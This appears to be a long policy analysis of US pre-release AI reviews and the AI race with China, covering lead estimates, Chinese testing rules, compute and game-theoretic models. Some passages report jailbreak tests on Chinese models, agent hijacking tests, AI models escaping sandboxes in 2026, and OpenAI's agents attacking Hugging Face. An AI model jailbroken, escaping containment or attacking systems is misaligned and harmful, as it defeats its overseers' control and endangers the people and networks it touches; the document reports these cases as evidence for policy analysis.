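Sacks warned in May that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system, and some people think it did so within weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the program as involuntary approval in practice. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, makes the same claim in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and argues that OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. A White House official, however, told Axios that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release their models.

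These events support Sacks less than they seem to. The government withdrew Fable 5 with export controls, a power it would have had even without the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that canceling the order would leave officials to deal with each company through back channels, without stable rules. That description also fits June fairly well.

Later delays are harder to count. The administration finished the detailed framework for reviews at the start of August but did not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how often the government uses its 30 days or whether it asks for more.

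OpenAI voluntarily slowed Astra by adding safety tests before its release, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It also delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks, longer than any delay the government is known to have imposed. Precautions can therefore delay research as well as sales.

### China's testing rules

China has required tests before public release for much longer than the United States has discussed them. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) uses China's record to answer people who say that regulation would give China the lead.

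Under a regulation that took effect in mid-2023, companies must register generative AI models with the government and test them before offering them to the public. They ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from subversion of the state to age discrimination, and it must answer acceptably at least 90 percent of the time. They also screen the training data. These rules are far more burdensome than either version of Trump's order, and they slowed companies down at first. Some companies waited several months for approval. Others moved from generative AI to industrial uses of the technology after seeing the requirements.

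Chinese models were far behind American ones when the rules took effect. The gap then shrank, though many people had expected it to widen, and by early 2025 DeepSeek's models were good enough to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology stocks. Sheehan thinks American companies have since regained some of their advantage. By a British estimate, models that anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese, were six to ten months behind the leading models at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind more recently (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

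Sheehan does not claim that regulation caused any of this, and the record doesn't show that regulation is harmless either. If the rules delayed Chinese developers by three months, a gap that shrank from eight months to five might have shrunk to two without them. An observer who sees only the five-month gap cannot tell whether the rules caused a three-month delay or none, because nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have progressed without the rules.

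Several other things could have closed the gap. Sheehan points to China's researchers and the engineering resources of its large technology companies, and argues that capital, talent and computing power matter far more than regulation. American chip controls may even have helped in one respect. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that being unable to buy more compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Copying may also have helped. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best answers and of having access to advanced chips covered by American export controls. If copying explains much of the progress, China's experience is a poor guide for a country in the lead, because the leader has no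 better models to copy.

The Chinese rules also delay only public release, so their history reveals little about what would happen to a country that halted research.

Even with those limits, the evidence refutes the claim that a country that tests models heavily before release is bound to fall behind. It also makes it harder to accept Trump's reason for canceling the May draft, which was that it would endanger the American lead, because a voluntary 90-day review is lighter than what Chinese companies went through. Anyone who still accepts that reason needs to explain why review would hurt American companies more. One possible explanation is that they depend more on sales of their newest models to pay for the next ones.

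Safety measures in China seem to have become less burdensome with practice. Regulators had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began meeting companies in 2022, and Sheehan credits years of these meetings with making enforcement faster and more reasonable. The government also issued narrow rules one at a time and revised them, instead of passing one comprehensive law. American testers could learn in the same way, but early delays would still be a loss, and they might come when the race is closest.

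Matt Petit, another contributor to the Atlantic Council's collection of views on the order, notes that the Chinese government pushes approved models quickly into industry. That may make up some of the time lost to testing, at least in the race to put AI to use. An American executive order can't push models into hospitals and local utilities in the same way, because they answer to states, cities and private owners.

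### What nobody has measured

All of these figures cover only what gets recorded, such as release dates and chips in use. They miss the friction that Krishnan worries about, because companies don't record the ideas that lose momentum while an experiment waits for approval. A developer could measure part of this friction by recording how long each experiment waits and comparing similar teams with and without a review. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both tightened their controls since July, are well placed to do this.

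Lost recruits are harder to count, because people who never apply don't explain why. Surveys of researchers who changed jobs would help, although they give many reasons for leaving, and some leave because a company is too careless about safety.

The largest hidden cost may be projects that never begin. The Chinese companies that gave up on generative AI in 2023 are a rare visible example, though nobody knows what they would have built. Secrecy about the rules could also keep projects from starting in the United States. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the review framework, and smaller developers fear that rules they cannot read will favor the largest firms, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). An investor who can't find out whether a startup's model would need a review may put the money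 elsewhere. The James Madison Institute also worries that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety. Companies have reason to keep quiet about any concessions they make.

Some of the missing figures would favor safety measures. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to use new models whose risks they cannot judge, so reviews might speed up adoption. Nobody has counted the customers who avoided an untested model, and nobody has counted the researchers who avoided a heavily regulated company either.

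## How close the race is and what coming second would cost

In 2026, safety measures and accidents caused delays of 11 days to several weeks. A delay that long matters a great deal if the United States is one month ahead of China, but very little if it is a year ahead. In the worked calculation, a one-month halt in research must reduce risk by 1.9 percentage points to break even if the average lead is eight months, and by 5.2 points if it is three. The estimates of the lead published in 2026 range from about three months to about eight.

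### The lead in months

Testers usually measure the lead by finding when a leading model first matched a trailing model's score. Most compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which run only on computers their developers control. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

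CAISI (2026), the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered another Chinese model in July. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, looked only at hacking. Epoch AI combined many tests into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks each kind of model can finish, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used Artificial Analysis's general index.

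| Source | Compared with leading closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, in four fields | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight models, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | open-weight models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |

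The gap has probably narrowed during the year, but by much less than five months. The estimates of eight months and three came from testers who used different tests and counted in different ways. In Epoch AI's data from 2023 on, the gap never fell below four months and averaged seven, the figure used in the worked calculation. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reached that same figure for GLM-5.3, a later version of the model the British tested.

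The choice of tests explains much of the spread. V4 was about two months behind by DeepSeek's own results and about eight by CAISI's. Developers choose which results to publish, and their models' training data may include public test questions. On a public test of software repairs, V4 scored 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On an unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made a Chinese model look bad. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a longer lag on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

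Easy tests also hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both scored above 94 percent on a set of high school competition problems, with GLM-5.2 slightly ahead. But GLM-5.2 scored only about half as high as Mythos Preview on the unpublished software test.

CAISI combined such results using a method borrowed from school exams. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Statisticians then find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which puts every model on one scale even if some models weren't given every test.

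Estimates of the gap also differ because there are several ways to turn a score into months. Leading models improve in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 says that matching the follower with the leading model just above it makes the gap look too short, and matching it with the one just below makes it look too long. scaling01 prefers drawing a smooth line through each country's models and measuring the distance between the lines, although that can hide a sudden change. Epoch AI's figures show how much the method can matter. The average gap since January was four months, or 8 points on its index. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that speed 8 points takes about seven months. Four months may still be the better figure if American models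 improved unusually fast in 2026.

A percentage gap is even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart. That gap could represent a few weeks or most of a year of progress, depending on how fast scores are rising.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured, and for any given model it is smallest on release day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

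Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast is probably unreliable, because followers have less to copy as they get closer.

For released models, a fair estimate of the gap is three to eight months, and the tests that developers could not prepare for suggest it is in the upper half of that range.

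### Compute and practical use

The American lead is longer when measured by compute. With training compute growing fivefold a year, an advantage of 7.2 to 1 equals about 15 months of growth (ln 7.2 ÷ ln 5 = 1.23 years). Export controls on chips are one cause of this gap.

Chinese models are closer to American ones than their compute would suggest, partly because Chinese developers are efficient and partly because they use distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges between its models and roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to three Chinese companies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted this way. If so, Chinese developers would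 find it much harder to take the lead than to stay close behind.

The compute figure may predict the future better than the model figures. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that calls for a longer American lead, argues that a developer with more compute can run more experiments, find better methods, and get more out of AI systems that do research. A six-month lead in models could therefore widen. But if China pooled all of its compute and the largest American developer had a quarter of America's, that developer would have only 1.8 times as much compute as China, a lead of about four and a half months of growth.

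It is not clear that the United States leads in practical use. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. Anthropic counters that businesses adopt them less than closed models. Mozilla finds that both open and closed models can do tasks that would take less than eight hours, so many customers would not notice a lead of several months. A figure based on hacking tests is therefore an unreliable guide for someone worried about factories and hospitals.

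### Models that outsiders have not tested

The estimates in months all cover released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and by late November employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were describing internal models far more powerful than anything on sale. The public figure is right if American and Chinese developers wait equally long before releasing a model, but if an American developer waits three months and a Chinese developer releases at once, the true lead is three months longer.

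Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models to themselves. If so, comparisons based on open-weight models overstate the American lead. Nobody outside these companies and perhaps the intelligence agencies knows which effect is larger.

This matters for safety measures because companies do automated AI research with their internal models. A 90-day review before release would make the United States look three months closer to China in every public comparison, even if American research continued at full speed. Critics could then wrongly cite the smaller gap as proof that the review had lost the country its lead.

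CAISI could gather better evidence of how capable American models are. Developers already let it test models before release, and it could run the same unpublished tests every month on their strongest models, released or not. Assessing China's position would require intelligence about unreleased models and about how many chips each project controls.

### Whether China is racing

The Chinese government and Chinese companies may differ in whether they are trying to come first and in how much risk they accept to do so.

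The public evidence mostly suggests that the Chinese government's strategy is to get AI widely used. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policy is to develop everything from chips to applications so that the country can put AI to work, and that artificial general intelligence is not policymakers' goal. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China is running multiple AI races*, a summary of an earlier article by Chan, lists efficiency, adoption and integration into physical machines as the areas in which Chinese companies compete. The House Homeland Security Committee takes a much darker view of China's aims, but it also describes a contest for users. It concludes that the Chinese state backs open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them.

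Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this pattern both to government policy and to constraints on the industry. If Chinese companies focus on adoption mainly because officials prefer it, they might continue even with plenty of chips, but if the main reason is a chip shortage, they might race as soon as it ends.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has also talked about building such systems. These statements help attract investors and staff, so they are weaker evidence than what the companies do. Chinese developers keep releasing models close to the frontier, often with few published safety tests, which fits the definition of racing fairly well.

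Chinese AI companies have much less money to race with, however. CAISI reports that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. Anthropic probably spends more than 200 times that much a year on research compute alone. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, since only real revenue brings further investment. Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai, but it has the same trouble buying chips. A Chinese company would probably need the state's help to come first, so government policy matters more here than any founder's ambitions.

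That policy could change quickly. Pooling the country's AI chips in one project would take only orders to the companies that have them, while building enough new chips to match the United States would take years. Companies can also change the direction of their research without being ordered to. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. OpenAI had kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked.

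A government that adopts a costly safety measure because China is not racing should make sure it can suspend the measure within weeks. This is easier if the measure is an agency guideline rather than a statute.

Any of these would be strong evidence of a national race: orders moving chips from rival companies to a single project, a sudden shift of those chips from serving customers to training, leading researchers who stop publishing and traveling, or a very large data center with no commercial customers. Not seeing these signs would be weaker evidence against a race, because a government could hide some of them, though a data center that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide.

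### The case for a lasting first-mover advantage

Anthropic's paper, published in May 2026, describes two hypothetical scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped most distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the United States has not acted, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster.

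The paper gives three main reasons why being ahead matters. The first is that AI increasingly helps to build better AI, so an early advantage can grow. The second is military. Anthropic expects that a government could start using a new ability, such as finding software flaws, within weeks, and says that the Chinese armed forces already buy DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The third is political, because automated surveillance could let a regime repress people with fewer human enforcers.

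Anthropic's best example is its own model, Mythos Preview, which helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American systems before anyone fixed those flaws.

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants the government to restrict, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The scenarios also compare a long American lead with a near tie, so they show more about the value of a longer lead than about the consequences of coming second. The paper argues that a near tie would tempt companies to skip tests and make governments reluctant to require them, and it does not ask for fewer safety rules.

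Automated research could make even a short lead valuable. Suppose an American developer is three months ahead when its AI systems begin to do research ten times as fast. Three months later, a Chinese developer reaches the same point and speeds up by the same amount. By then the American developer has made 30 months of progress at the old speed. It stays that far ahead as long as both work at the new speed, though the Chinese developer still reaches each level only three months later.

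The leader is still three months ahead, but the gap in ability has grown tenfold. Whether coming second is a disaster depends on what the leader can do in those three months that the follower cannot undo.

### The case that rivals catch up

Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, think a country would lose very little by coming second. The Moon race ended when somebody landed on the Moon, but nothing similar will end a competition in AI. A country that is ahead one year still has to compete the next. They argue that the only way to win for good would be to use the advantage to disable the rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They consider this a catastrophe and a moral abomination, and they want anyone who means this by "winning" to say so.

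Anthropic agrees that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but disagrees about how much a country can gain or lose in a contest that never ends.

Arbel and Tokson expect rivals to catch up mainly because knowledge about AI leaks. Companies publish methods, copy each other's products, hire each other's researchers and train on each other's models. DeepSeek's quick answer to o1 is one example. In another, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found that by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had essentially matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, with a combined score of 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades, but Arbel and Tokson attribute those leads to factories and skills that are much harder to copy than software.

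They also doubt that self-improving AI would change this. They think it would give a lasting lead only if progress became exponential, but returns to research usually diminish, and chips and electricity would limit both countries. The three-month example shows that a large gap in ability can open without exponential growth. But they are right that the gap would close again if progress slowed, and that a rival's AI would eventually start improving itself too.

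Hacking provides some evidence on how long an advantage lasts. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models managed it in six or seven. So within about three months a Chinese developer had part of the ability, but not the most dangerous part. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

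A head start of a few months can be enough to break into many networks or to protect them, but probably not to defeat a nuclear power. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. If China came first, American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, but they would not protect Americans from spying or theft, or prevent China from selling surveillance systems to other governments.

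Critics can reply that Arbel and Tokson's moral objection restrains only people who share it. Chinese leaders might use a brief advantage in ways that American leaders would not, and Americans cannot rule this out. This is a reason to give some weight to the worst case, but not to treat it as the normal result of coming second.

The worked calculation uses the critics' assumption on this point, subtracting the same 54 points whether the United States finishes a day or several years behind. If followers catch up within months, finishing a few days behind should subtract far fewer points. A short delay would change the winner mainly in nearly tied races, so when it made the United States lose, the margin would usually be small. On Arbel and Tokson's view, the break-even risk reduction for a short delay could be a small fraction of the figure in the table.

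### How participants split in the Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in which participants played advisers to the president and argued about the race during a simulated crisis. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. They then heard that an American company believed it had already done so and wanted the government's support.

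Participants who thought the first country would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even though this meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American developers. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

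Everyone had the same information about what China was doing, but they disagreed about what general intelligence is, how much time remained, and how long a first-mover advantage would last. RAND's summary does not report how many people took each side, and the exercise cannot show which side was right. It does suggest that proof that China is racing would not end the American argument, because officials who were certain of this still disagreed about what to do.

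Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an advantage would last. One way is to measure how many months the rival lags on unpublished tests. If automated research gives leaders a lasting advantage, that lag should grow as American companies automate more of their work. If knowledge leaks as fast as Arbel and Tokson think, the lag should stay level or shrink. The government could also test what a lead is worth in a conflict by having one team attack a realistic network with the newest models while another defends it with models six months older. If the defenders usually hold out, coming second by six months is less dangerous than critics fear.

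### How careful Chinese developers are

If China came first, the result would also depend on how safe its system was. There is a good deal of evidence about one kind of safety, which is whether a model refuses to help people do harm.

Chinese models have done badly on safety. In 2025, NIST tested DeepSeek's most secure model with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. The model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

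More recent results are mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, though many more than American ones. No publicly known attack hijacked it when it worked as an agent. But it never refused to build working attacks on software when the request did not sound malicious. Since GLM-5.2 is open-weight, users who run their own copies can also remove its safeguards.

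These models are in use in the United States whatever happens in the race. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. The article also reports that the White House's voluntary reviews do not seem to cover open-source models so far. An American rule that covers only closed American models would not reduce the risk from these open models.

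Refusal tests are not good evidence that a Chinese system is much more likely to escape its makers' control. A model can refuse every question about poisons and still break out of a sandbox, and the best-documented escapes of 2026 involved American models. Loss of control depends on how a developer trains, isolates and monitors its most capable internal systems, and outsiders know much less about this in China than in the United States. American developers have started to give outside evaluators a kind of access that Chinese developers have not. Even limited inspections of internal monitoring at a few Chinese companies would be more informative than many more refusal tests.

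For now, it is reasonable to assume that a Chinese system would be easier to misuse, while leaving open whether it would be harder to control. In the worked calculation, the risk from a Chinese system affects the result less than the size of the lead does.

### A lead as time to spend on safety

Many people want the United States both to stay ahead and to be careful, and they combine the two by treating a lead as time to spend. A country seven months ahead can spend one month on safety and still be six months ahead. Anthropic similarly says that a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for the most advanced systems.

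One objection is that each halt in research shortens a country's lead. A country seven months ahead could easily stay ahead after one six-week halt, but halting that long for each of the next four models would use up most of its lead, perhaps before the most dangerous model arrived. The size of the lead is also uncertain, so a government that gives up three months of it could have five left or none.

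One answer is that a lead does nothing for safety if nobody is willing to use it. If people reject any delay with a seven-month lead because the lead might shrink, they will probably reject it with a 12-month lead too. Arbel and Tokson warn that the idea of a race gives developers a convenient excuse for neglecting safety, and that excuse would work however long the lead was. People who argue for a longer lead on safety grounds should therefore say how much of it they would use, and for what.

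Some ways of using a lead to improve safety do not shorten it. Firefox's developers repaired their browser while Anthropic went on with its research, and a developer can study a new model's behavior while it trains the next one. Only safety measures that halt research need to shorten the lead.

A lead that shrinks during a halt can also recover. A country with several times as much compute as its rival may gain ground in ordinary months, so it could halt occasionally without falling behind in the long run. If it gained one month each year, for instance, it could halt for one month a year indefinitely.

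Safety research done during a halt is likely to be more useful if the halt comes late, when the models available for study resemble the dangerous ones. But if AI is doing research ten times as fast by then, a month's halt gives up ten months of progress at the old speed, and the temptation to carry on will be much stronger. A government that plans to use its lead for a late halt needs to decide beforehand what would make it stop.

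Nobody has yet measured how much of a lead a halt uses up. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. OpenAI paused some of its training twice between those releases, but the pauses can hardly explain why the gap shrank by 31 days, because the model that K3.1 Pro matched was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September. A proper test would compare a paused developer's internal models with Chinese ones each month, before and after the halt.

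## Whether American safety measures change what China does

How much of its lead the United States loses in a halt also depends on how China responds. People on both sides of the argument usually leave this out. They treat China's conduct as unknown but fixed, and assume that an American safety test cannot change whether China is racing.

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common version of the critics' argument. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China slows down too. Since China won't, they conclude, America can't. Supporters of no-regret measures also treat China's choice as fixed when they call a measure worth adopting "whether or not China is racing." That reasoning is sufficient only if the measure doesn't affect whether China races.

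### One changed entry

This example uses the compulsory test again, with the same values for the United States as in the first example. Because China may respond to the test, the columns below describe what it would do without one.

| | China would race | China would not race |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 55 | 70 |
| Test, and China's conduct stays the same | 50 | 90 |
| Test, and China is reassured and does not race | 90 | 90 |
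| Test, and China takes the delay as a chance to race | 50 | 50 |

If the test reassures China, one entry changes from 50 to 90, and requiring the test becomes the better choice in both columns. If China takes the delay as a chance to race, a different entry changes from 90 to 50, and going without the test becomes better in both columns. The right choice could therefore be obvious in either case, but an official who looked only at the first two rows would think it depends on how likely a race is.

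Much weaker responses can matter too. Suppose China has an 85 percent chance of racing if there is no test. If the test doesn't change that chance, testing averages 56 points and not testing averages 57.25, so the test is a mistake. But the test becomes worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a race by just over three percentage points. If the chance without a test is instead 50 percent, testing scores well above not testing, and the test would do net harm only if it raised the chance of a race above about 69 percent.

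The "on balance" sense of no-regret has the same weakness, because a government can skip estimating the probability of a race only if the measure doesn't change that probability. The more effective test averaged 57 points in a race, compared with 55 without the test, and 90 compared with 70 if there was no race. If China would certainly have held back without the test, the test does net harm once it raises the chance of a race above about 61 percent. A six-week delay is unlikely to raise it that much, but supporters still have to make that judgment about China, which calling the test no-regret was supposed to make unnecessary.

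### Reassurance, exploitation and indifference

American safety measures might reassure China if its leaders are racing mainly because they expect the United States to race. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each country's attempt to protect itself provokes the other and leaves both worse off. The United States has reacted to China this way. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030 and American defense and technology circles immediately took notice. If a Chinese plan can make Americans hurry, American caution might make Chinese officials hurry less, provided they can see it and believe it is sincere.

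Other people expect China to exploit any delay, a view expressed in the title of Leavy's (2026) opinion piece, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. China may keep going at the same speed while the United States waits, which the 50 in the original table already includes. Or China may speed up because it now has a chance of finishing first, which is an additional loss. Critics whose argument depends on the additional loss need evidence that China could go faster and has chosen not to. A shortage of chips makes it less likely that China has been holding back.

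China might also be indifferent to American safety measures, because its developers are mostly competing with each other. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match Liu's own specialist work within a year. Liu keeps working because, if one person slacked off, "other companies' models would develop all the same." Liu also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI and wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone. An American safety test would not change either motive. China also adopted its own testing rules in 2023 without waiting for the United States to do the same, which is another sign of indifference.

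American measures could also slow China without any decision in Beijing, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. In Gan's model of two countries, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, though this figure follows from Gan's other assumptions and is not a measurement. The leader could cut the share of its compute used for research from half to just under 1 percent and still never be overtaken, although its margin would shrink. But if the follower keeps racing, some rules that make the leader's own system safer, such as a monthly ceiling on risk, raise the world's total risk in the model. They slow the leader late in the process, so the follower catches up when both systems are very capable.

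China's likely response also depends on the measure. Chinese officials could read a public testing rule as a sign of restraint. Better protection of model weights helps the United States keep its lead, but it gives Chinese officials no reason to relax, because it is partly meant to keep them out.

### What people in China have said

The best account of Chinese opinion is Sheehan and Zhuang's *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026). Some mainstream Chinese media covered the pacing letter of July 2026 and similar statements by Sam Altman and Anthropic executives, but the government did not respond officially.

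On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. He argued that America could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed, so he asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation. Within days, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering," and the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script." State editorials described the plan as a way to hold Chinese companies back and then use the resulting lead to write the world's rules without China.

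Sheehan and Zhuang point out that this criticism overwhelmingly targeted how Amodei described China and only lightly touched on slowing down. Similar proposals without the demands on China had drawn no official attack over the summer, which is consistent with their reading. But the September essay also attracted more attention and appeared shortly before a summit, which may also explain the different response.

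The episode shows why it is difficult to slow down safely. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation would make a slowdown less risky for the United States by lengthening its lead, but they also make the slowdown look like an attack to China, whose response matters most. A government could adopt safety rules on their own merits and leave chips to a separate law, but Chinese officials would still notice both.

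Some Chinese commentators would probably not be reassured by anything. In the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes experts who think that Americans calling for a slowdown and Americans opposing one both want to contain China. If Chinese leaders believe this, they will learn nothing new from any American choice about testing. Yet two days earlier, the same newspaper had published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in which experts called for cooperation and said that even the winner of a race could not escape AI's risks. A state newspaper has reason to print both arguments, because Washington is at fault in both.

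Outside official channels, Sheehan and Zhuang found skepticism instead of outright rejection. Some people doubted Amodei's motives, and others the feasibility of a slowdown. In private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about the risks of the most advanced systems and an interest in slowing development as one response. Chinese experts who talk to an American think tank may be unusually open to the idea, and their interest is still far from becoming policy. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim that China won't slow down.

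Beijing's response to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos would be more informative, and it may come soon. Washington was frightened enough by Mythos to restrict the most capable American models, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Beijing would do the same. Jie Tang, a cofounder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have such a model before the end of the year. If Chinese regulators restrict it and cite the American precedent, that will be evidence that they pay attention to American measures, but if they restrict it for their own reasons, American measures may not have mattered.

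### When one competitor holds back

Gan's model of three competing laboratories calculates how rivals respond instead of assuming it. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories get through this period in 18 months if they race, and in 69 months if they follow the common rule that is best for all three together.

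| | Compute spent on research, restrained laboratories | Compute spent on research, others | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | none restrained | 50% | 75% |
| One holds back | 0.06% | 35% | 57% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | none | 6% |

When one laboratory holds back almost completely, the other two slow down only partly. The risk falls by 18 points, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. One reason is that modest cuts in research cause little delay. Because a laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing, halving research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute extends its timeline only from 18 months to about 22.

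In this model, restraint by one laboratory can make the others slow down, speed up or do nothing. The effect of slight restraint depends on how large the prize for winning is compared with what each laboratory keeps anyway. With three laboratories, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times as large and speed up if it is less than that. In Gan's main example the prize is exactly three times as large, so slight restraint has no effect on the others.

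Gan models companies, not states, but applying the same formula to two countries suggests that a leader should be careful, because its restraint could prompt a rival to speed up when the same restraint between equals would not. Suppose the prize is again worth three times what each country keeps anyway. If American restraint raises China's chance of winning from 20 to 30 percent, each month of extra speed becomes about 10 percent more valuable to China, relative to everything it has at stake. If the countries start level and American restraint raises China's chance from 50 to 60 percent, each month becomes about 14 percent less valuable. A country far behind has little reason to speed up until the leader comes within reach.

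Gan's inputs are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. If the risk from racing is 25 percent instead, the common rule still lowers it, to about 4 percent, but the benefit is much smaller. Each laboratory in the model also picks one level of research for the whole period, so it cannot hold back for a few months, see whether its rivals do the same, and then decide whether to continue.

### An experiment with pairs of people

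*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes a game in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Each game lasted at least five rounds, after which every further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

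The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60 percent.

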